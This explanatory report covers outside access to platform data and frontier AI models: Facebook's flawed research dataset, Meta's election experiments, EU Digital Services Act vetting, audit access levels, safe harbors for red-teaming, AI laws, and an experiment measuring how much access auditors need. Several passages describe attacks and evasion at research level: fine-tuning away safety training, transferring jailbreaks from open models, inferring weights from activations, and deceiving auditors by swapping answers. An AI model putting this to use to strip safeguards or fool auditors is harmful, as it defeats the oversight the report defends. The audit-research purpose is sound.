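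Noise can also bias an analysis. Suppose a researcher uses clicks to predict comments. If the true click counts have a variance of 16 across links and the noise has a variance of 8, an ordinary regression would find a relationship only $16/(16+8)$, or two-thirds, as strong as the real one. According to *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, noise can also exaggerate a relationship or reverse its sign. Because researchers know how much noise Facebook added, the paper's corrections can remove the bias, but they cannot recover the lost precision.

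A second team can still reproduce a study, because Facebook added the noise before it released the file, so everyone who uses the same version starts from the same numbers. But the original numbers turned out to matter, and outsiders could not compare the released ones with them.

### Half of the American users were missing

On 10 September 2021, Facebook told researchers that the American figures were wrong. It had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half its US users, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The error did not affect other countries.

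ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher in Italy, with discovering the error. According to Engadget, the error came to light because of a transparency report Facebook had published in August. Reproducing the earlier studies would not have exposed it, since every team had the same incomplete file. Researchers needed a second set of figures, which they had only because Facebook had chosen to publish it.

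The data omitted the less political half of users, so a study of how much false news Americans saw would have described only people with a visible interest in politics. Researchers again needed Facebook's help to measure the effect of the error. In an addendum to a research note published a few weeks before the announcement, one group describes accepting an invitation from Facebook's academic partnership team to find out how the error had affected its analysis.

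### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram users

The second collaboration went further by letting academics test what happened when Facebook and Instagram changed what people saw. King and Persily recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead it, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Seventeen academics took part, alongside researchers employed by Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called.

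The team explained in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) that the academics chose the research questions and that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academics also had final say over the papers' text. Meta's researchers ran the experiments and handled the raw data, which the academics could not search for themselves. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company did not pay the academics.

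The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the results. One experiment enrolled 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, and a randomly chosen group of them stayed off the platform for the last six weeks before the election. The team reported that leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that the effect missed the significance threshold in the registered plan.

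Most of the experiments had little effect on political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Users saw more untrustworthy content, but their polarization did not measurably change. Another experiment, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads for some of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization or turnout. Removing reshared posts, however, left users knowing less about politics.

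These results apply to individuals over weeks or months. If Facebook has changed how politicians campaign or what newspapers print, it has done so for both groups in an experiment, so comparing the groups will not reveal it. Meta's Nick Clegg nevertheless presented the studies as more evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. Some of the academics disputed the company's account, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*.

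Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as an outsider and published his assessment alongside the first papers. He called the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. But he thought the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

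Wagner found that Meta mostly kept its promises, according to a report on the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*, but he was concerned about the company's influence over the agenda. In the university's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The order in which the papers appeared could give the public a misleading first impression even if every paper was sound.

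### The feed that changed during the experiment

Guess and colleagues compared the newest-first feed with Facebook's ordinary algorithm, but Meta changed that algorithm during the experiment. At the start of November 2020, it introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes to push down untrustworthy news about the election. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and his colleagues drew attention to this. They estimated that the changes had cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reports.

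As a hypothetical example, suppose 4% of posts come from untrustworthy sources under both the normal algorithm and the newest-first feed. If emergency changes cut the algorithm's share by 24%, to 3.04%, the newest-first feed will appear to show 32% more untrustworthy content than the algorithm, even though the two shares are normally equal. In the real experiment, the emergency changes covered only part of the three months, which would make the distortion smaller.

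Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time. The company and its academic partners also said it had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. An editor of *Science*, which had published the paper, said no correction was warranted, but that the journal cared about how people cited the paper with another election coming. Meta and its partners were defending the researchers' independence, but the main issue is that the measurements can be accurate for the feed in late 2020 and still be a poor guide to the feed in a normal month.

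The University of Michigan's Social Media Archive holds the studies' de-identified data and code, and vets applications from other researchers to use them. Participants consented to their data being used only for research on elections or for checking the studies' findings. A second team can repeat the published calculations without asking Meta. Repeating them would not settle Bagchi's objection, because the data include the effects of the emergency changes. A new experiment at a quieter time might settle it, but only Meta can change its users' feeds.

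### What the law changed

Companies soon became less willing to share. Twitter, now X, withdrew free data access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Social Science One had already urged regulators in 2020 to make sharing compulsory, which the EU did with Article 40 of its Digital Services Act.

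The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026. The Commission classified it as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services and the EU regulates general-purpose AI models under a different law.

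Researchers can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts anyone can see, but for non-public data they need the help of a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator (European Commission, 2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data, which opened in late October 2025. The regulation's examples of what researchers may request include records of what individual users saw, data behind recommendations, and the results of a platform's internal tests.

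To become a vetted researcher, an applicant must belong to a research organization, declare independence from commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. Applicants must also justify each kind of data they want and show that they can protect it. The status covers one project. A university researcher outside the EU can qualify, but a newspaper or a commercial auditing firm generally would not.

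Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. That coordinator is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) lists 15 of the 25 services then on the list as the Irish coordinator's responsibility.

If the coordinator agrees, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that names the data, the dates of access and the security terms. Under the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must also propose another way to provide access. The delegated regulation adds that commercial considerations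 may justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator where the platform is established | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days |
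| Finish mediation | Platform and coordinator, with the researcher if invited | 40 working days |

The process would last about eight months if each step took the full time allowed. The coordinator can decline mediation, and its decision stands if mediation fails. Platforms can also go to court. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the Irish law firm Matheson advises that a platform may need to appeal quickly if it believes a researcher is not entitled to any data.

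The coordinator also decides whether the platform may send researchers a copy of the data or must provide a secure research environment with individual logins, access logs and enough computing power for the project. The platform cannot hinder the research by adding its own rules on storage or deletion, or by limiting the use of standard software. GSK's "periscope" might not have met these terms.

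The regulation requires platforms to give vetted researchers the documentation they need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. This duty bears directly on the dispute over the 2020 experiment, because a team studying a feed would have good grounds to ask for a list of emergency changes. A platform that thinks the list would expose a serious weakness in its service can warn the coordinator and, where possible, offer other information instead.

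### The first year of applications

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied through the new portal on its first day. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal guidelines for moderators. The Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi report in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that they failed on five of seven points. They had not proved that they worked for universities, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also given too little detail about security, the data they needed and what they would publish.

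Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, but the team still prepared its application much like a research grant and found that regulators treated it as a legal case. The researchers acknowledge that they applied before much of the official guidance existed. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which will be easier at a large university than at a small one.

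Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said at a conference in September that they had approved none of them, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

Part of the difficulty is that applicants have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller called those published so far highly superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". She argues that companies exploit this by treating the word as if it meant only predefined, aggregated datasets. Outsiders have to guess what else to ask for, which an experienced platform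 employee would know.

The Commission has been quicker to enforce access to public data. In December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data. It has also accepted commitments from AliExpress and opened other proceedings. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so the Commission could have fined X much more.

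Companies still handle requests for public data very differently. A March 2026 talk, also summarized by Bruns, reported that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The two companies may have received different kinds of requests, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that approval still depends heavily on the company's attitude.

### Getting the same data twice

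Coordinators must publish an overview of every reasoned request, including the topic, the platform, a description of the data and the terms of access. A second team that wanted to check a vetted researcher's findings would therefore know what data to request.

However, the second team could not just reuse the first team's files. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prohibit sharing the data with anyone outside the original group, including peer reviewers, and warn that this will make results hard to validate. The second team would have to submit its own application, persuade the coordinator that its project contributes to understanding a systemic risk, and wait for a decision, which could take 80 working days or more. Checking an influential finding about elections should qualify, but the regulation has no separate procedure for verification, and no coordinator has yet ruled on such a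 case.

A second team whose application succeeds might still receive different data from the first. Users delete posts and close accounts, and the regulation does not require platforms to keep a copy of what they gave the first team. Social Science One's dataset was noisy and, for a time, omitted half of Facebook's US users, but two teams could be sure they were working on the same file. Coordinators already set the terms of access and take storage periods into account, so they could offer vetted researchers the same assurance by requiring platforms to keep each extract in a secure research environment for a few years.

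## Proposals and rules for researcher access to frontier models

EU law lets vetted researchers apply for data about what people see on a social media platform, but it gives them no comparable way to examine the model behind a chatbot. Researchers usually need the developer's consent to examine the internals of a frontier model, and even those who only send it prompts can lose their accounts. Since 2023, researchers have published several proposals to change this. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also written rules for outside scrutiny, but few of these rules give outsiders access to the models.

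### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate results of its calculations), and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, documents and the company's own test results.

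The questions below might come up in an audit of a chatbot that is supposed to refuse to help with weapons.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How many of these 400 dangerous requests does the chatbot answer? | Did the model refuse, or did a separate filter block its answer? |
| Grey-box, with word probabilities | When the model refused, how close was it to complying? | Where in the model does the refusal arise? |
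| White-box | Does further training on a few harmful examples undo the refusals? | Did the company know about this weakness before release? |
| Outside-the-box | Did the company know about this weakness before release? | Does the model resist an attack that the company never tried? |

Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues class word probabilities as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, in their black-box level. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some further training as grey-box and testing a version of the model without its safety training as black-box. A "black-box audit" could therefore be done by a stranger with a paid account or by an invited evaluator who can switch off the safety filters. A second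 team that knew only the label could easily run a different test. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank that has studied the security of outside access to closed models, recommends a shared set of access levels, according to Smart Thinking (2026).

### How deep an auditor needs to go

Black-box tests are good at finding failures and poor at ruling them out. Suppose an auditor sends $n$ randomly chosen prompts and none draws a harmful answer. The highest failure rate $p$ that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

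$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if 3,000 test prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 harmful answers a day on a service that handles a million similar prompts daily. That figure applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker will look for unusual ones.

This problem is central to Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt would most weaken a refusal, instead of guessing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. White-box access also lets an auditor retrain the model, and experiments have shown that retraining on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a model's safety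 training.

Casper and colleagues also give an example in which internal access could provide evidence that a fault is absent. An auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Prompting can reveal cases where it does, but cannot rule them out. If the auditor could not tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers. It would not be conclusive, because the auditor's method might have missed the signal.

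*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and defends it on the grounds that black-box tests examine the system as it would really behave, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. These tests are also by far the easiest to repeat, since a second team may need only an account and the prompts. The evidence for white-box methods comes mostly from open models, and Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one. None of these papers measured how much each level of access improves an audit, but a later experiment attempted to.

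The access researchers need depends on their question. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published studies and interviews with AI researchers. It found that most tests of a model's abilities needed only prompts and answers, but explaining the results required more than that. One researcher had published explanations of a model's odd behavior that assumed the company had trained it on human feedback, then learned from several sources that it had not.

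Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs", which would give approved researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Researchers could see word probabilities, train the models further, learn how the company built them, compare families of related models, and keep using older versions after newer ones come out. Bucknall and Trager left out direct inspection of weights and activations, which they considered too sensitive to allow for methods that were still immature. A few months later, Casper and colleagues wanted such inspection included, so the two papers differ mainly over whether its benefits already justify the risk.

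### Two ladders

Charnock and colleagues also treat information about the model and time to evaluate it as parts of access, and they describe three levels. At the first, evaluators can only query the model and receive limited information about it. The second adds word probabilities, the ability to train the model further, and detailed descriptions of the company's tests. The third provides full access to the model's internals and the company's complete test reports and transcripts.

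The length of access can matter as much as its depth. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, evaluators mostly reuse existing tests and can't rerun the ones that fail. The paper is not entirely clear about time, however. It says evaluators at the first level have too little time to design their own tests, but its table gives them at least 20 business days, the same minimum as at the second level.

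Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how confident a reader can be in the conclusion. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" range from a short test of one system to permanent inspection of a whole company. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several model versions, some internal information; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between a company's documents and its practice | $300,000–600,000 |
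| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews; months | Careless safety work, selective reporting of good results | Fraud, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything; years | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections; continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

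At the second level, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, so the audit includes some reproduction. Only the fourth level requires separate teams with no shared dependencies to verify the auditors' results, and Brundage and colleagues considered that level infeasible when they wrote. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, so readers of either kind of audit would usually rely on one team.

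### Theft, copying and cost

Companies' most serious objection is that an auditor could steal the model or help someone else to do so. Keeping the weights on the company's servers does not fully prevent this. In a simple layer of a model, the numbers that come out, $y$, are the numbers that go in, $x$, multiplied by the weights: $y = Wx$. If $x$ has $d$ entries, an auditor who records $x$ and $y$ for $d$ independent inputs can arrange the records as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and calculate

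$$W = YX^{-1}.$$

Real models are more complicated, but Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could infer approximate weights without great difficulty. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design.

Casper and colleagues replied that a company could let auditors run white-box methods through a controlled connection that limits what they can take away. One version would work like OpenSAFELY, except that auditors would get a mock model as well as mock data. The company could object to a request, such as one for complete activations, and an independent party would settle the dispute. Where remote access is too restrictive, auditors could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet designed a remote system that was secure, flexible and comprehensive enough for a rigorous audit.

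They also argue that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. This is a fair point about know-how, but auditors still add to the number of people with access. An auditor who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

Copying a model takes less access than stealing it, because a competitor can collect its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. Any paying customer can attempt this, so it is a weak reason to refuse an auditor who sends a few thousand prompts. The case for refusing is stronger when the auditor wants a version without safety training, because its answers could be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers, under confidentiality agreements, and having a board independent of the company's own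 research decide who qualifies. They accept that this could limit what researchers publish. A second team might then need the same clearance just to read the method.

Audits also take up the company's staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that lawyers do not negotiate each audit from scratch, and one staff member to coordinate the work. Outside researchers may have to pay for their queries, and a doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that running enough of them for statistically significant results could get "pretty expensive" without free credits from OpenAI.

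### When testing breaks the terms

A researcher with an ordinary account can run a black-box audit without asking for permission, but doing so may break the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the methods that safety researchers use, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material.

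These rules make audits harder to repeat. A team without the company's permission risks losing its accounts if it runs the same prompts as a team that had permission. Researchers who are unsure what they may publish sometimes share their methods only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues based this account partly on informal conversations with other researchers and acknowledge that the sample is skewed. It leaves out researchers whom the rules deterred from doing such work, so the problem could be worse than they describe.

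Safe harbor proposals ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy for reporting faults, which usually means keeping a fault confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for doing this work, and would let them appeal mistaken suspensions. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers, as the University of Michigan does for the Meta election data, and each institution would answer for misuse by the people it approved.

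Someone who wanted help with a weapon might also claim to be a researcher. The legal promise would give them little protection, because it depends on what they did, not what they said beforehand. But in 2024 Meta and Anthropic each reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could have withdrawn its protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal law, which in some countries prohibits generating certain images even for a test.

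OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends safe harbors. It further recommends that companies handle researchers' appeals quickly and that policymakers create an access program with an independent mediator.

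### Keeping the model still

Permission to test is of little use to a second team if the company has withdrawn the model. Dong and colleagues found that this had often happened. Bucknall and Trager, Longpre and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues all want researchers to keep access to a fixed version of a model after a newer one is released.

A fixed version has to include the weights, the instructions the model receives, the filters around it, the tools it can use and the rules that send a user's request to one model or another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for cases where the model stays the same but the company changes any of the rest. A chatbot could give 12 harmful answers in March and 22 in April just because someone relaxed a filter. Charnock and colleagues warn that if evaluators get 20 business days before release, the company may change the model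 so much in that time that the released version differs from the one they tested.

Storing old models costs much less than running them all for the public. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. To make an audit repeatable, a company would also have to store the settings and load the model again when an approved team asked. Outsiders would still need some assurance that the company had loaded the right model. At the second assurance level, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the answers of the audited and deployed models. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that readers know when those conclusions no longer apply.

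To reproduce an audit, a second team needs to know what the first auditors did, even if the model has been perfectly preserved. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each audit come with a standard summary of who the auditors were, what they examined, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports in the study left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access.

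For the audit with 400 dangerous requests, the card might record that the prompts were 40 scenarios worded ten ways each, that the filters were on, that two people judged each answer, and that the company saw a draft before publication. A reader could then judge the margin of error, and a second team could choose the same settings. If the prompts were secret, the card would list them as secret without including them.

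### Rights of access and duties to disclose

Laws on frontier AI differ in whether they let anyone in or only require the company to publish something.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outsiders who get access |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints |
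| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Evaluators who work with a company that signed |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the US House | Auditors whom the company hires |

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the company's documents are not enough or if it suspects serious risks. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts. It can fine a company that refuses. But researchers cannot apply for this access the way they can apply for platform data under the Digital Services Act.

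The Code of Practice describes one way for companies to meet the Act's requirements. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. For monitoring after release, evaluators should also get the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not define "appropriate" precisely. Charnock and colleagues argue that their first access level is the minimum it allows, a reasonable but unofficial reading.

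SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Penalties may discourage false claims, but neither law gives outsiders a way to check a company's claims against internal evidence.

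The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. The auditor would be entitled to access all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, an organization licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether the safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

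Some of the reporting rules resemble an audit card. The annual audit report would have to describe its method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The licensed organization would have to disclose any material limits on its access. The company would publish the annual report with redactions, explain the reason for each, and keep the full version for as long as it had a frontier model in use, plus five years. The bill is less clear about whether the government would see the full report. One passage requires the company to send officials the redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

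A second team would get little help from these provisions. The company could forbid the annual auditor from copying documents or taking notes away, so the auditor might have no evidence to pass on. Both rights of access belong to organizations that the company retains, so a university researcher who doubted their findings could not use either.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that, as of September, the House had taken no action on the bill since referring it to two committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. If passed, it would also stop states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, auditing and incident reporting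 for catastrophic AI risks. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws this provision targets. California could then be unable to add a right of access to SB 53, even if the federal version proved weak.

### Twenty million conversations

None of these rules gives researchers a routine way to study what a chatbot says to its users. Auditors can see how it responds to their test prompts, but the record of what it told users, including teenagers and people who were ill or angry, is in the company's logs, which are as private as patient records. Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot see these conversations, unlike public posts on social media.

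The largest known transfer of such logs to outsiders came from a copyright dispute. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers filed similar claims. OpenAI argued early on that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The publishers later asked for users' conversations, partly to learn how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

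OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. That would have protected many more users, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search, much as readers of the Study 329 paper had to trust the drug company's list of side effects. A search for exact quotations would miss close paraphrases. The judges also accepted that conversations without copied text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense.

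The full sample is also more useful for an audit. If ChatGPT did something harmful in one of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14% with 95% confidence. If a thorough search found none, the true rate would probably be below one in 6.7 million. An auditor could not make either estimate from a file containing only conversations the company had selected.

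De-identification is harder for conversations than for most hospital data. Software can remove names, addresses and account numbers, but someone who asks for advice about a custody case may describe their job, their town and their children's illnesses in a single message. Many conversations consist almost entirely of the kind of social history that the MIMIC team deletes. The users in the sample never agreed to have their conversations used in a lawsuit, and some discuss people who have never used ChatGPT.

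The court restricted the logs to lawyers and experts, who may use them only under a protective order that limits how they handle confidential material. This works well for reproducing results within the case, because two opposing sides hold the same fixed file and each has strong reason to look for the other's mistakes. But the public will learn only what appears in open court or in unsealed documents, and safety researchers cannot ask to reuse the file.

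In a less confrontational version, a company could offer safety researchers a fixed random sample of conversations through a platform like OpenSAFELY. This would make it fairly easy to count how often users mention suicide, but judging whether the chatbot answered them well usually requires someone to read the conversation. An AI model could do most of the reading, but the auditors would still have to read some conversations to measure how often the model was wrong.

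## An experiment on how much access, data and compute an auditor needs

The case for giving auditors deeper access to frontier models rests mostly on examples and on attacks developed on open models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tries to measure what deeper access is worth, and tests whether an auditor who is refused it can make up for it with more queries or more computing power. If so, a company that wants to keep its model's internals secret could offer the auditor those instead.

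### Training the auditor at every budget

The auditor in the experiment is a small neural network called a probe. The researchers train it on examples with known answers, such as replies already labeled as honest or as lies, and test it on new ones. They vary the number of queries (data), the size of the probe (compute), and how much information from the model the probe receives (access). At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. Higher levels add a raw score or word probabilities, and then hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and answer) one at a time, beginning near the output. Even the lowest level lets the auditor query the model, which investigators of the 2026 Hugging Face breach could not do with the main model involved.

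The researchers train a probe at every combination of the three resources and record its score. They then connect the combinations with equal scores, as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height. If many queries with little access score the same as a few queries with more access, an auditor can trade one for the other. If extra queries never improve the score, they cannot make up for limited access.

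Drawing such a map requires full access and the right answers, so a regulator who wanted one for a closed model would need the company's help. The scores are also minimums, since a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

The maps also overstate how well an auditor would do. The team ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, and the maps show the run that did best on the test data. A real auditor gets one attempt and cannot tell whether it was lucky. For one of the language models, the best run with only the reply text had an AUROC of 0.81, while the average was 0.78. Some of the fairness results below come from the maps, but the lie-detection scores are averages over all 64 runs.

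### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for person $x$, and $A$ marks the person's group, the gap is

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|.$$

A lending model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which marked the group. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalized others for it. They trained the probes on 1,155 of the classifiers and then used them to estimate the gaps of 253 others, with 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

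More data and compute reduced the average error more than greater access did. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is seeing enough of them.

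The team used the same 500 sets of queries for every classifier, so it tested the probes on new models but not on new queries. This gave the probes an advantage that an auditor might lack.

An outsider could check the lending model's gap without a probe. With $m$ randomly chosen applicants from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is $\sqrt{(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.55)/m}$, so about 1,200 applicants per group would reduce it to 0.02. Choosing each query based on earlier answers might lower the number of applicants needed. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) explores this approach, but Goyal and colleagues did not test it.

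### Swapped answers

A company under audit might not report its model's real answers. If an auditor asks a lending model about an applicant and the model rejects her, the company could instead report the approval that the model gave to a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they looked for a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and substituted the model's response to that input.

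Probes given only the yes-or-no answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of probe size or number of queries. Either answer is plausible, and a probe has no basis for judging which is right without information about the model. Averaged over all budgets, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The average with all of this access was still only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance at any level of access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

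These results depend on how the company cheats. When the team tried a cruder swap that ignored confidence, the substitutes had raw scores close to zero, and an auditor who could see those scores could detect the swap almost perfectly. A more careful company might also forge the hidden-layer data. The simulated company handed over genuine internal data from the wrong input, and the team did not test whether the probes could detect a forgery. An auditor with the model's weights would not need a probe, because they could run the query themselves and compare the answers.

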